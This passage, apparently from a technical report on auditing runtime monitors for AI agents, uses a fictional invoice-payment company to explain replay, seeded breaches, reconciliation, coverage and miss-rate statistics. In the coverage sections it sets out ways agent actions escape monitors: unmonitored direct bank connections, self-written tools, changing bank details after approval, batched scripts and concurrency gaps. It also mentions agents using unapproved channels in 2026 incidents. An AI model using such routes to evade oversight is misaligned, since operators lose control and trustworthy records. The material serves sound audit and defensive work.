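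Once the auditor has a full set of outside records, the claim is verifiable at both companies. Checking it against those records verifies it at the first company and shows that it is false at the second. A vendor can therefore be right that its claims about a monitor are verifiable even when those claims are false.

In a verifiability test, an outsider gets a claim, the records and some access, and the testers see whether the outsider can check the claim and what result they reach. *Hearsay* (2026) comes close to such a test. Its researchers ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses (the software that drives an agent), then asked AI models from three vendors and a panel of people about the runs, giving them only the records. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record. A reader's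 ability to say what went wrong is therefore weak evidence that they have checked the record. Zhao and colleagues propose a fuller test, which nobody has yet run on that method. Testers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, re-sign the shortened log, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable".

### What each test can show

The tests that vendors and auditors use on monitors support different premises of the assurance case.

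| Test | What the tester does | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing hashes and signatures | Recalculates the fingerprints in the log and checks who signed them | Records |
| Replay | Runs an old decision again from its recorded inputs and rule version | Version, records |
| Seeded breaches | Plants breaches and counts how many the monitor flags | Decisions, and effect if the tester follows them to the bank |
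| Reconciliation | Matches the log against a record that someone else wrote | Coverage, records |
| Crash and fault injection | Breaks parts of the system on purpose | Effect, records |
| Second verifier | Writes separate checking software and compares its verdicts with the vendor's | Outside check |

Recomputing the hashes shows whether entries have changed since the monitor wrote them. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) reports 70 trials in which researchers altered policy files, saved states or log entries, or deleted an entry, and the system stopped at a verification step every time. According to the paper, an attacker who could write to everything could still replace all the files and recompute the hashes. Passing the check also doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when they were written.

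Replay checks whether a decision follows from what the monitor recorded. For a 12,000-euro payment in March, the auditor loads the rules then in force, enters the recorded amount and approval status, and sees whether the software holds the payment again. For a suspected split, the auditor also needs the classifier, the threshold and the payment history as they stood at the time. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design in which separate sources each sign one fact, such as that a software build passed its tests. A third party can later check those signatures, confirm that the evidence belongs to the request, and apply the policy again. Replay is possible because the policy is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same decision.

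Replay also reproduces mistakes. Software that permitted a payment in March because it compared 9,500 pounds with a limit in euros will permit it again in the replay. Inputs can be wrong too. Salfeld-Nebgen says that a valid signature shows that a source attested a fact, but not that the fact is true.

Language models make replay harder, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores the model's answers and supplies them from the log during replay. In strict mode, it reruns the surrounding code and reports the first event that differs. This tests the surrounding code but not the model, which isn't run again. *Faramesh* (2026) replays only the authorisation decision, not the agent's reasoning. With this approach, the invoice company could run March's payments through a proposed rule and count the extra alerts without moving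 any money.

A replay's reliability depends on the records it uses. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that its retained logs included the names of the tools that agents called, but not always the arguments and results. When the test software could not extract a decision from the model's output, it entered a default, and the records don't distinguish these defaults from the model's actual decisions. Two runs could therefore agree only because extraction had failed in both. An auditor of the invoice monitor should ask what the monitor records when the classifier returns no score.

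Seeded breaches test whether a monitor's decisions are right, because the tester knows the correct answers in advance. The tester must keep the list of seeded breaches outside the monitor's log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps a separate record of every fault it injects, including a guardrail that logs "pass" for a request that violates the policy. Published results for monitors vary widely. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor called Aegis that blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, while *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on monitoring agents with physical bodies, reports a miss rate of 38.7%. A perfect score on chosen attacks doesn't show how the monitor would do on others, and the number of seeded breaches needed to support a stated miss rate is a statistical question.

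Through reconciliation, an auditor can trace payments from the bank's list to the monitor's log to find any the monitor never recorded, and trace entries from the log to the bank's list to find any for payments that never took place. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

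The method fails when the second record lacks the needed information. The bank has no record of supplier lookups, and it may not know who made a payment. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which an email gateway shows four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three. A person using the same account may have sent the fourth. The bank's list would have the same weakness if a clerk and the agent shared a login.

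Fault injection tests a monitor under conditions that seldom occur in ordinary use. The tester might stop the monitor between its decision and the payment, or discard the bank's confirmation so that the agent retries and may pay the supplier twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) keeps the model's proposed actions fixed during its fault trials and examines what happened in the target database. *ZeroGate* (2026) had eight processes compete for three units of quota, and its gate admitted three and refused five. *ZeroGate* treats each of its ten scenarios as a single history that can't show how often failures happen, and it did not test power loss or corrupted storage. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes also recording the random seed and the fault schedule, so that engineers can recreate the conditions of a failure after fixing it.

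Any operator can run a fault test by switching the monitor off for five minutes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking all actions during an outage is the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees. The vendor may promise this in its manual, but the test will show whether payments stop. The tester should also read the log after each crash. When *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* left the final log entry half-written, the software cut the log back to the last complete entry and carried on. This left the log well formed, but at the invoice company the payment that the lost entry was meant to record might already have gone out.

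A second verifier can help catch bugs in the vendor's verifier. Suppose the vendor's verifier has a bug that makes it print "valid" for an empty log. A programmer who hasn't seen its code could write another verifier from the published specification and run both on good logs and deliberately damaged ones. If the two verifiers agree, the specification is probably clear enough for outsiders to check a log without the vendor's help. Both may still make the same mistake if the specification is wrong or if both programmers misread the same paragraph. Rerunning the vendor's verifier is weaker evidence because it repeats any bugs.

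None of these six tests shows that the encoded rules match the written policy. To check that, accountants still need to judge sample cases without seeing the monitor's answers.

### A good design and a month of good operation

Financial auditors distinguish a well-designed control from one that works in practice. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors. It treats a control as effectively designed if the control would prevent or detect significant errors and fraud when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it works as designed and the people operating it have that competence and authority. The invoice company's approval rule could be well designed and still fail in the second week of March because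 the head of accounts payable went on holiday and left a colleague her password.

The vendor's claim about approvals covers all of March, so it needs evidence from throughout the month. Replay and reconciliation use March's own records and can cover every payment, whereas a breach planted on 3 March shows only what the monitor did that day. PCAOB gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period and to tests close to the date of management's own assessment of its controls. It also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them, which is good advice for planted breaches too. It ranks methods from weakest to strongest: asking people, observation, reading documents, and performing the control again. Asking people, which includes sending a vendor a security questionnaire, is never enough on its own.

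Under the standard, it also takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry. One genuine payment above the limit, together with a complete approval record that has no approval for it, refutes the claim about March, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every such payment. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, PCAOB allows a control to count as effective despite an occasional deviation. A vendor who writes that the monitor held "every" payment gives up that allowance, and might do better to state a tolerated number of exceptions before the month begins.

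### When a check settles nothing

Suppose the invoice company made 300 payments above 10,000 euros in March. The auditor finds valid approvals for 294, but a server has lost the records that would show whether the other six were approved. A pass/fail report gives 98% compliance if it counts those six as failures, and 100% if it counts them as passes or leaves them out. The auditor knows only that compliance was between 98% and 100%.

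Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor mark the six as undecidable, name the record that would have settled them, and report its loss as a separate finding. A missing field can leave many more cases undecidable than a missing server. Nian and colleagues prove that when every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule needs, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. A log that gives amounts without currencies could leave compliance with the 10,000-euro rule undecidable for the whole month. In financial auditing, PCAOB's standard requires an auditor whose work the company has restricted to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

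*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a company can still rely on an AI auditor when deciding whether to accept a change to its software. The auditor is RepoAudit, a program that uses a language model to look for bugs in code. The system returns Pass, Pass with Exceptions, Fail or Inconclusive. The result is Inconclusive if required evidence is missing, out of date, damaged or from a different configuration, or if no answer arrives in time. The company's policy then determines whether to block the change or let it through as a recorded exception. The system keeps this status separate from the numerical score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a gap in the evidence.

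The evaluation used 80 runs of RepoAudit, 40 on each of two OpenAI models. When the active model changed from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-4.1, the system withdrew the old model's evidence and published a result of Inconclusive. Applying a stricter policy to unchanged evidence changed the result from Pass with Exceptions to Fail. Recalculating after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one setting and 1.62 seconds for 1,000 settings, within the five-second limit declared beforehand.

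The 1,000 settings were copies of one bundle of evidence on a single computer, and the task was a toy benchmark with one type of bug. The experiment therefore shows that software can withdraw an outdated verdict quickly. It didn't measure RepoAudit's accuracy or how staff respond to an Inconclusive verdict. If a gate returned one twice a day, I suspect someone would soon create a standing exception.

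The consequence also affects how people treat records. If undecidable payments carry no penalty, a manager who forgot to get an approval is better off when the record disappears. The invoice company's contract could count undecidable payments as failures once they exceed 1% of the total. The six missing approvals would exceed that limit at 2%, so the vendor and operator would have a reason to keep a second copy of the records.

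### How long a result lasts

Later changes to the monitor can't affect the finding that 294 payments in March had approvals, so that finding doesn't expire. But any of the update triggers listed in the assurance case can undermine the inference that the monitor will do as well in April.

Version binding ties a result to the configuration that produced it. In the system that Lupo and colleagues tested, the configuration's fingerprint includes the model, the prompt and the code under examination, and the system rejects evidence with a different fingerprint. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) includes the versions of the policy and the risk estimator among the inputs to each replay, so an upgrade produces a visibly different run instead of a silent drift in results. Version binding works only for visible changes, so it can miss a model that the provider has replaced under the same name.

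Expiry times reduce the risk from unseen changes but don't eliminate it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, every signed fact has an expiry time, after which the system rejects it. If a signed fact from the supplier list is valid for five minutes and the supplier is removed in the fourth, the system would still accept the outdated fact until it expires. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples but doesn't measure how well any particular expiry period works.

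Test reports could include the same kind of condition. The report on the invoice classifier might be valid until 30 June or the next update trigger, whichever comes first. The date would be based on a judgement about how quickly unseen parts of the system change.

Continuous assurance replaces the dated report with a verdict that software recalculates as evidence arrives. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constantly monitoring their "posture". TAIP puts a claim at the top of a tree, with objectives and risks below it and tests at the bottom. Each test has a success rate, each point above the tests gets the weighted average of the scores below it, and the software compares every score with a threshold. The system that Lupo and colleagues tried on RepoAudit is a later implementation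 of TAIP.

Averaging is a weakness here, as it was for confidence in the seven premises. Suppose the company gives decisions a weight of 0.8 and a score of 0.99, and coverage a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.60. The overall score is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912.

In TAIP's illustration, anything from 0.90 upwards is green, so this monitor would be green even though four in ten payments may be bypassing it. The framework still records the failed part as an exception. The later implementation also lets a company mark parts of the tree as mandatory, so that a failure in any one of them fails the whole claim. For the invoice monitor, all seven premises should be mandatory.

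The evidence for TAIP itself is thin. Lupo and colleagues scored thirteen existing frameworks on a scale they had designed and found that none was ready for continuous assurance. They then gave TAIP a passing level on the same scale. Their worked example is an invented firm with 2,000 staff introducing Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The RepoAudit experiment adds real software and timings, but it doesn't include a comparison with a company that simply repeats its tests every month.

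For the invoice company, the speed of the calculation hardly matters because some of the evidence is updated much less often. The company could check hashes every hour and stage a breach every morning, but the bank's list might arrive overnight, and accountants might judge sample cases twice a year. A dashboard should therefore show the date of the newest evidence for each premise, since a green light recalculated a second ago may depend on a comparison of the rules made last autumn.

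## Coverage: does every relevant action reach the monitor?

Suppose the invoice company's agent has two connections to the bank. Nearly all its payments go through the gateway, where the monitor checks them. The second connection, which an engineer set up for urgent payments before the company had a monitor, goes straight to the bank. Each month it carries only 400 of the agent's 2,000,000 actions, but 10 of the 200 splitting breaches, or 5%.

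Those ten escape however accurate the monitor is. A classifier that never missed a split would still catch only 190. With a miss rate of 10%, it would also miss 19 of the 190 that reach it, and the total would be

10 + 0.10 × 190 = 29.

Halving the miss rate to 5% would reduce the total to about 20. Sending urgent payments through the gateway would achieve about the same reduction without changing the classifier, and would probably take far less work.

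The monitor in this example covers 99.98% of actions but only 95% of breaches. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will prefer to quote the first. Most of the 2,000,000 actions are harmless lookups, so missing a small payment route barely lowers the overall figure. Breaches may also be concentrated on such a route, because someone who splits invoices to avoid approval also has a reason to mark them urgent.

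An auditor can't detect this gap from the monitor's log alone. Numbering the log's 1,999,600 entries wouldn't help, because an action that never reached the monitor never received a number. A dishonest vendor could also omit entries, but this gap can occur even when the vendor is honest. The log provides the numerator of the coverage figure, but the denominator has to come from a source that records payments whether or not the monitor checked them.

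### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for a component that is supposed to check everything. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource. It has to meet three conditions:

- Always invoked: nobody can reach the resource without going through the monitor.
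- Tamper-proof: nobody can alter the monitor without authority.
- Verifiable: the monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

An operating system can come close to meeting the first condition because the processor stops ordinary programs from reading the disk directly. A monitor for AI agents has no such protection unless someone sets it up. The invoice company could do this for payments by giving the bank credentials only to the gateway, so that the agent cannot log in itself. Nobody can list in advance every route open to an agent that can browse the web or write and run its own code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that bypasses the monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The paper calls complete interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant" and recommends that high-risk deployments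 restrict code execution or confine it to a controlled environment.

The paper also assumes that agents don't study the monitor and plan around it. In March 2026 it described this assumption as reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. In several incidents later that year, agents used channels their developers had not approved, which made the assumption look even weaker.

A monitor can also miss an action because its rule names the wrong thing. Tallam describes one version, called "approval evasion", in which the policy requires approval for a named action and the agent achieves the same effect through another. If the invoice monitor requires approval only for releasing a payment, the agent could change the supplier's bank account number after a human has approved the payment. Tallam would require approval for the power to cause the effect, whatever the action is called. The company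 would then have to count changes to bank details as relevant actions and check that they reach the monitor too.

A vendor who calls a monitor "tamper-proof" should say who is unable to tamper with it. An operator can keep the agent from altering the monitor by running it elsewhere and giving the agent no password for it. Keeping out the operator's own administrators is much harder, and at the invoice company the person most likely to tamper is an engineer who raises the threshold to reduce complaints. Tallam assumes that the decision-making engine is trustworthy, and the design does not address its compromise. If someone did take over the engine, rerunning recorded decisions could expose those that contradict the policy, but only if the intruder could not also rewrite the records.

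Only part of the invoice monitor can meet the third condition. In an afternoon, a programmer could read the code that looks up a supplier and compares an amount with 10,000 euros. But nobody can verify the splitting classifier by reading it, and replay would only repeat its mistakes. A sensible compromise is to keep the part that intercepts and holds payments small enough to verify, and to treat the classifier as a separate component and measure its error rates.

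### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Even a monitor that met all three conditions could enforce only some policies. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches one run of a program step by step and halts the program before a step that would break the policy. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if each violation shows up within a single run, after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties.

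"Pay only approved suppliers" qualifies, and so does "get approval before paying more than 10,000 euros", because getting approval the next day doesn't undo the violation. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" does not qualify, because the agent could always pay an outstanding invoice later. Adding a 30-day deadline lets the monitor report a late payment, but a monitor that can only block actions still can't make the agent pay.

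Other policies can't be checked from a single run because they concern what the agent would have done in a different case. Suppose the company forbids the agent from paying suppliers from the manager's home town sooner than others. One run shows when a supplier was paid, but not when the agent would have paid an identical invoice from a supplier elsewhere. A tester would have to submit matched invoices and compare the results.

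The written rule on splitting has a different problem, because payment data don't include deliveries. The monitor could settle more cases if it also received purchase orders and delivery notes. The encoded substitute, the rule about two invoices within seven days, does qualify. The monitor doesn't need to recognise the first half of a split, because blocking the second payment prevents the breach.

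Schneider's result describes what is possible for a monitor that observes every relevant step, which is the assumption that the urgent connection violates.

### Breaches that take several steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* has the subtitle "Policies on Paths", where a path is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Its standard example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may have permission for both, and neither step looks wrong alone. The paper defines a policy as a function

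π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a store of facts about other tasks and other agents. The number is the probability that the action would break the policy. The paper admits that current systems mostly use it as a rough severity score, because nobody has enough labelled records of real violations to calibrate it.

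Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If the agent may release payments, π is 0 for every payment it releases, including the second half of a split. The invoice company's three rules need progressively more than this:

| Rule | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | The proposed payment and the current supplier list |
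| Approval above 10,000 euros | The proposed payment, and whether the path contains an approval for it |
| No splitting | The proposed payment, and earlier payments to the supplier from other tasks |

The last row matters because the agent may pay one half on Monday and the other on Thursday, as two separate tasks. A monitor that starts each task with an empty history will miss the split even if it records every step of both tasks. Asking a human to approve Thursday's payment won't help unless the monitor also shows that person Monday's payment.

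The monitor usually doesn't need to keep the whole history. The paper proposes keeping a small set of values that the monitor updates after each step. To catch split invoices, the monitor could keep a running total for each supplier over the past seven days and flag any payment that takes the total above 10,000 euros. This would also catch three invoices of 4,000 euros each, which the two-invoice rule misses because any two of them total only 8,000.

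The shared store can also let violations through when agents act at the same time. If two copies of the agent each propose to pay the same supplier 9,000 euros in the same second, both checks may read a total of zero, and the monitor may allow both payments. The paper describes a reference implementation, made by the company Kyvvu, in which updates to the shared store take a moment to spread, and acknowledges that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. The monitor could lock a supplier's total while it checks a payment, but this would add some delay.

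Path-dependent rules also make a gap in coverage worse. The figure of ten escaped splits assumed that both halves of the other 190 went through the gateway. If the first half of a split goes out through the urgent connection and the second through the gateway, the running total is 9,000 euros too low, so the monitor allows the second payment. The vendor's tests won't reveal this if the tester sends both halves of every seeded split through the gateway.

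### Where to put the monitor

The placement of the monitor determines what it can observe and how an action might get past it.

| Placement | What it can observe | How an action can bypass it | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own code | The plan, the context and the proposed action | The agent skips the check or runs other code | Source code and version |
| Tool gateway | The tool, inputs and result of each call | A direct connection to the bank | Connection settings, the list of who holds bank credentials, the gateway's log |
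| Operating system or network | Programs, files and connections, but seldom the amount or purpose of a payment | A connection that the rules already permit | Firewall and sandbox rules, records of refused connections |
| Protected hardware | Tool calls, as at a gateway | A program outside the protected machine | A signed report of the software that loaded, and the log |

A monitor inside the agent's code has access to the most information but is the least able to ensure that every action is checked. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the monitor and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without the monitor. An auditor who reads the code can confirm that it contains a check, but not that the agent ran the check every time. According to the paper, Kyvvu's agents call the policy engine before each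 step. A buyer of any product with that design should ask what happens if an agent doesn't make the call.

A monitor at a tool gateway receives the supplier, the amount and the account number in a form it can check. But it misses actions taken through direct connections that bypass the gateway, and one call can hide many actions. If the agent writes a script that pays 40 invoices and asks a tool to run it, the gateway may record only "run script". The company could run such scripts in a sandbox, a closed environment that passes each operation to the monitor separately.

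Controls in the operating system or network can close routes but can interpret little of what passes through them. Tallam describes a network layer that controls which machines may communicate, with what encryption and how often, but has no information about the agent's plan or whose authority it is using. A firewall can't distinguish a split from two honest deliveries. It can, however, refuse every connection to the bank that doesn't come from the gateway, which would have cut off the urgent route on the first day. In Tallam's design, the identity system also issues short-lived credentials that grant only the powers the agent needs for the action. An auditor can test the whole arrangement by trying to pay a test supplier one euro from the agent's machine without using the gateway.

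Some companies rent an agent as a service and control none of these places. They receive the provider's logs afterwards, so their monitor can report breaches but not block them, and it covers only what the provider chose to log.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious placement of the monitor, which in theory comes closest to being "always invoked". Its system, Omega, runs agents on a cloud server with an untrusted owner, using processors and graphics chips that protect memory from that owner. Inside the protected machine, the agent runs at the lowest of three privilege levels and has no network access of its own. Every tool call must go through software at a higher level, which checks it against the policy, forwards or refuses it, and logs it.

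Unlike the other placements, Omega also gives auditors attestation, a procedure in which the hardware signs a report containing fingerprints of the software that loaded. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that anyone who successfully checks the report can trust that the result came from a genuine Omega system in the stated configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly. It doesn't address whether the policy is the right one, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use.

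The experiments did not test the barrier that should keep an agent from altering the monitor, because the prototype lacked the separation between privilege levels and the researchers ran it without the trusted boot procedure. In trials of five kinds of attack, each with 20 user prompts and repeated ten times, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. But the tools were mock-ups, the researchers wrote the policies with those attacks in mind, and for one kind of attack the policy's success depended on a user refusing to confirm. The trials show that the policies stopped forbidden calls that reached the check, but not whether an agent could bypass the check.

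The part of Omega that everyone has to trust includes Linux, which is far too large to meet Anderson's third condition. Policies written in the published policy language can track earlier actions only by counting how often the agent has called a function. The invoice company's policy could therefore cap the total number of payments its agent makes, but it couldn't add up what the agent has paid each supplier. Omega also can't control an old program on another server that still has the bank password.

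### "Complete by construction"

Tallam writes that audit records in the five-plane architecture are "complete by construction". A central engine makes each decision, and enforcement points in the network, identity, endpoint (the machine or program where the agent runs) and data systems carry it out. The engine writes one record for each decision, and each enforcement point adds what it did. This is an improvement over four systems with separate logs, because completeness doesn't depend on programmers remembering to log things.

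For an auditor, though, complete records would mean a record of every action that took effect. That follows from two premises:

1. Every action that took effect had a decision from the engine.
2. Every decision left a record.

The architecture supplies the argument's second premise, but the argument assumes the first, which is coverage. The engine made no decisions on the 400 urgent payments, so its log could record every decision correctly and still omit all 400.

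Tallam also states the first premise, as the principle that the monitor is present at every point in the agent's operation. But the paper lists the monitor's dependence on the agent software as a limitation. The software has to provide a place to attach the monitor at each of seven stages, and most agent software does so at only some of them. When discussing gradual adoption, Tallam makes the more careful claim that a partial installation gives complete evidence "for the points it mediates", which a vendor could defend.

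Even then, the records are complete only under three conditions. The agent must have no credentials or connections of its own, or the first premise fails. The engine must make a separate decision for each payment, or a script that pays 40 invoices leaves one record. The third condition concerns the second premise. Tallam's engine creates a provisional record when it sends out a decision and seals the finished record after the action, so the vendor must store the provisional record safely before the payment leaves. Otherwise, a crash before the finished record is sealed could erase the only trace of the payment. An auditor can check each condition, the last by stopping the software between the payment and the sealing and looking for the provisional record.

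Tallam's published tests don't address the first premise. The reference implementation simulated the agent and the four enforcement systems, so no real agent could go around the engine. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the software reconstructed what might have happened from a subset of the records and never ruled out an action that had taken place. This method is useful when some records are unavailable, because each record refers to related ones and an auditor can notice that one is missing. But an urgent payment has no record, and the log may contain no reference to it, so an auditor could miss it.

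Tallam also proposes a measure called mediation coverage, the fraction of the seven stages at which the monitor can intervene. This differs from whether every relevant action reaches the monitor. A gateway that checks only finished tool calls scores 1/7, or 14%, even if every payment passes through it, while a monitor attached at all seven stages scores 100% even if a second, unmonitored agent pays invoices from the same account. A buyer who reads "full mediation coverage" should ask what share of the bank's payments appears in the log.

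### Finding the missing payments

To measure coverage for March, the auditor gets the full list of outgoing payments directly from the bank and looks for a log entry with the same reference, amount and receiving account as each payment. At the invoice company, 400 payments have no entry, and all 400 came through the urgent connection.

Next, the auditor puts those payments back into the suppliers' histories and recalculates the seven-day totals. Suppose the log shows 9,000 euros to a supplier on 4 March, and the bank's list shows another 9,000 to the same supplier on 6 March. An accountant then checks whether there were two deliveries. The recalculation would flag each of the ten splits whose parts fall within seven days, along with some honest pairs. Finding slower splits would require totals over a longer period, which would flag more honest pairs.

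Some mismatches are harmless. A payment that the monitor logged on 31 March may appear on the bank's list on 1 April, and one line on that list may cover a batch of 30 invoices. A bank account missing from the auditor's list is a more serious problem, because its payments produce no mismatches at all. The auditor should therefore compile the list of accounts from the company's ledger and ask each bank to confirm which accounts the company holds, without relying on the team that runs the agent.

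The company must also decide whose payments to count. Its policy forbids anyone from splitting an invoice, including a clerk working on the bank's website, but the vendor may have meant its claim to cover only the agent. If so, the clerk's payments should be counted separately, and the claim should read "payments by the agent".

Coverage is easy to check for payments because a bank keeps its own records. The auditor would need the supplier database's change history to check changes to suppliers' account numbers, and the mail server's records to check emails. Where no outside record exists, the vendor can describe how the monitor intercepts an action but can't give a coverage figure that anyone could check.

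Reconciliation finds a payment the monitor missed only after the money has left, so how long a gap can last depends on how often the company reconciles. If an engineer opens another direct connection on 2 April, a monthly comparison could leave it unnoticed until May. If the company instead checks a list the bank sends overnight, it could find the connection the morning after its first payment.

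## Correct decisions: what test counts show about misses and false alarms

The monitor can still make the wrong decision about a payment that reaches it. It may let a breach through, which is a miss, or flag a payment that the policy permits, which is a false alarm. To count either mistake, a tester has to know the right answer under the written policy. The tester can't get that answer from the encoded rule, because software may apply the seven-day rule perfectly and still miss a payment split over a longer period.

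### Which rules software can decide

Koch offers seven fields for encoding a rule and a rubric for deciding whether a monitor should enforce it. A rule suits a monitor if harm has to be stopped before the action, software can observe the relevant facts in time, the rule can be stated precisely, applying it takes little judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the outcome leaves clear evidence. The approved-vendor rule and the approval gate in the procurement example meet these criteria. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

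The rule on splitting gets a mixed score on Koch's criteria. Stopping the payment in time matters a great deal because the money is hard to recover, but the monitor lacks some of the relevant facts and the rule isn't clear-cut. Koch sends ambiguous, high-impact cases to a human by default. Under that approach, the classifier chooses which payments an accountant looks at, and its performance is measured against the accountant's judgement. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and hasn't tested whether two people would give the same rule the same score.

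Even precise rules can leave some cases uncovered. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that lists what an agent may do, what it must refuse and what it must pass to a human. In one example, an agent that makes bank payments may pay without asking if the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000 pounds, the payee isn't new and certain other conditions are met. It must ask a human if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if a new payee would get 1,000 pounds or more. It must refuse if the customer's identity checks haven't passed or the payment matches a sanctions list.

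A low-risk payment of 3,000 pounds to a familiar payee is too large for the first rule and doesn't trigger the other two. A payment of 500 pounds to a new payee falls into a similar gap. Mavračić presents these as selected rules, so others in the card may cover both cases. The paper's listed validator checks cover missing fields, impossible dates, invalid outcomes and mismatched references. They wouldn't reveal a gap like this because they don't test whether every payment matches a rule, or whether 2,000 pounds is the right limit. An engineer could look for gaps by generating payments across the whole range of amounts and risk scores and listing those that match no rule, or that match two rules with different outcomes.

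### Who decides what counts as a split

For the hard cases, somebody has to supply the right answers, called labels. An experiment in *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) shows how much the choice of labeller matters. The paper's monitor, VeriWeave, allows an action, denies it or sends it to a human for review. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and gave each a provisional label. Two people with relevant experience then labelled all 150 independently, without seeing the provisional labels or the monitor's decisions.

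The two annotators agreed with each other on every scenario but disagreed with the developers on 30. In all 30, the developers had chosen review, while the annotators would have allowed the action. VeriWeave sent those cases to review, so its accuracy was 80% against the annotators' labels and would have been 100% against the developers'.

Perfect agreement between annotators is limited evidence of reliability here, because the scenarios were simplified and each came with its facts and a summary of the relevant law. An accountant with two real invoices and no delivery notes has a harder job. Raw agreement can also overstate reliability when breaches are rare. Two accountants who each called 5% of pairs splits at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by giving 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. VeriWeave's developers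 and the annotators agreed on 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.70.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits a monitor's measured accuracy. Suppose two accountants at the invoice company judge 300 pairs of invoices. They agree that 90 are splits and 186 are honest, and they disagree on the other 24, or 8%. The monitor can match only one accountant on each disputed pair, so its accuracy, averaged over the two, can't exceed 96%. A vendor who reports 99% on those pairs has either used one accountant's labels or left out disputed pairs.

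The miss rate is even more sensitive to how the disputed pairs are counted. If the monitor flags all 90 agreed splits and 6 of the disputed pairs, its miss rate is 0% if the disputed pairs count as honest and 16% (18 of 114) if they count as splits. A third accountant with a casting vote would produce a single figure but wouldn't make the policy clearer. The vendor does better to publish both figures so that the operator can decide whether to rewrite the policy.

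Even when a tester seeds the breaches, the tester's labels are correct only if the company's accountants would also call those cases breaches. The accountants should therefore judge a sample of the seeded splits, mixed with legitimate pairs, before anyone runs the test.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester plants n splits and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate is m, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of this result is

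(1 − m)ⁿ.

A high miss rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is close once n exceeds about 50. For the invoice monitor, it gives these results:

| Independent breaches, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Expected misses among 200 breaches, at the bound |
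|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002 |

After 1,000 catches out of 1,000, the vendor can claim a miss rate of at most 0.3%, or up to 0.6 expected misses a month. That is a good result, but a monitor with a 0.3% miss rate would still let at least one split through in about 45% of months. These figures exclude splits that bypass the monitor.

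The 95% describes the testing method, under which a monitor with a miss rate above 0.3% would pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that this monitor's miss rate is below 0.3% also depends on what people knew about the monitor before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The bound holds only if the tester fixed the number of tests in advance and reports all of them. A monitor that misses 1% of splits has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. If the vendor runs 20 separate batches of 300, the chance of at least one clean batch rises to about 63%, and the vendor could publish that batch alone. An auditor should therefore ask for a dated test plan and the results of every run.

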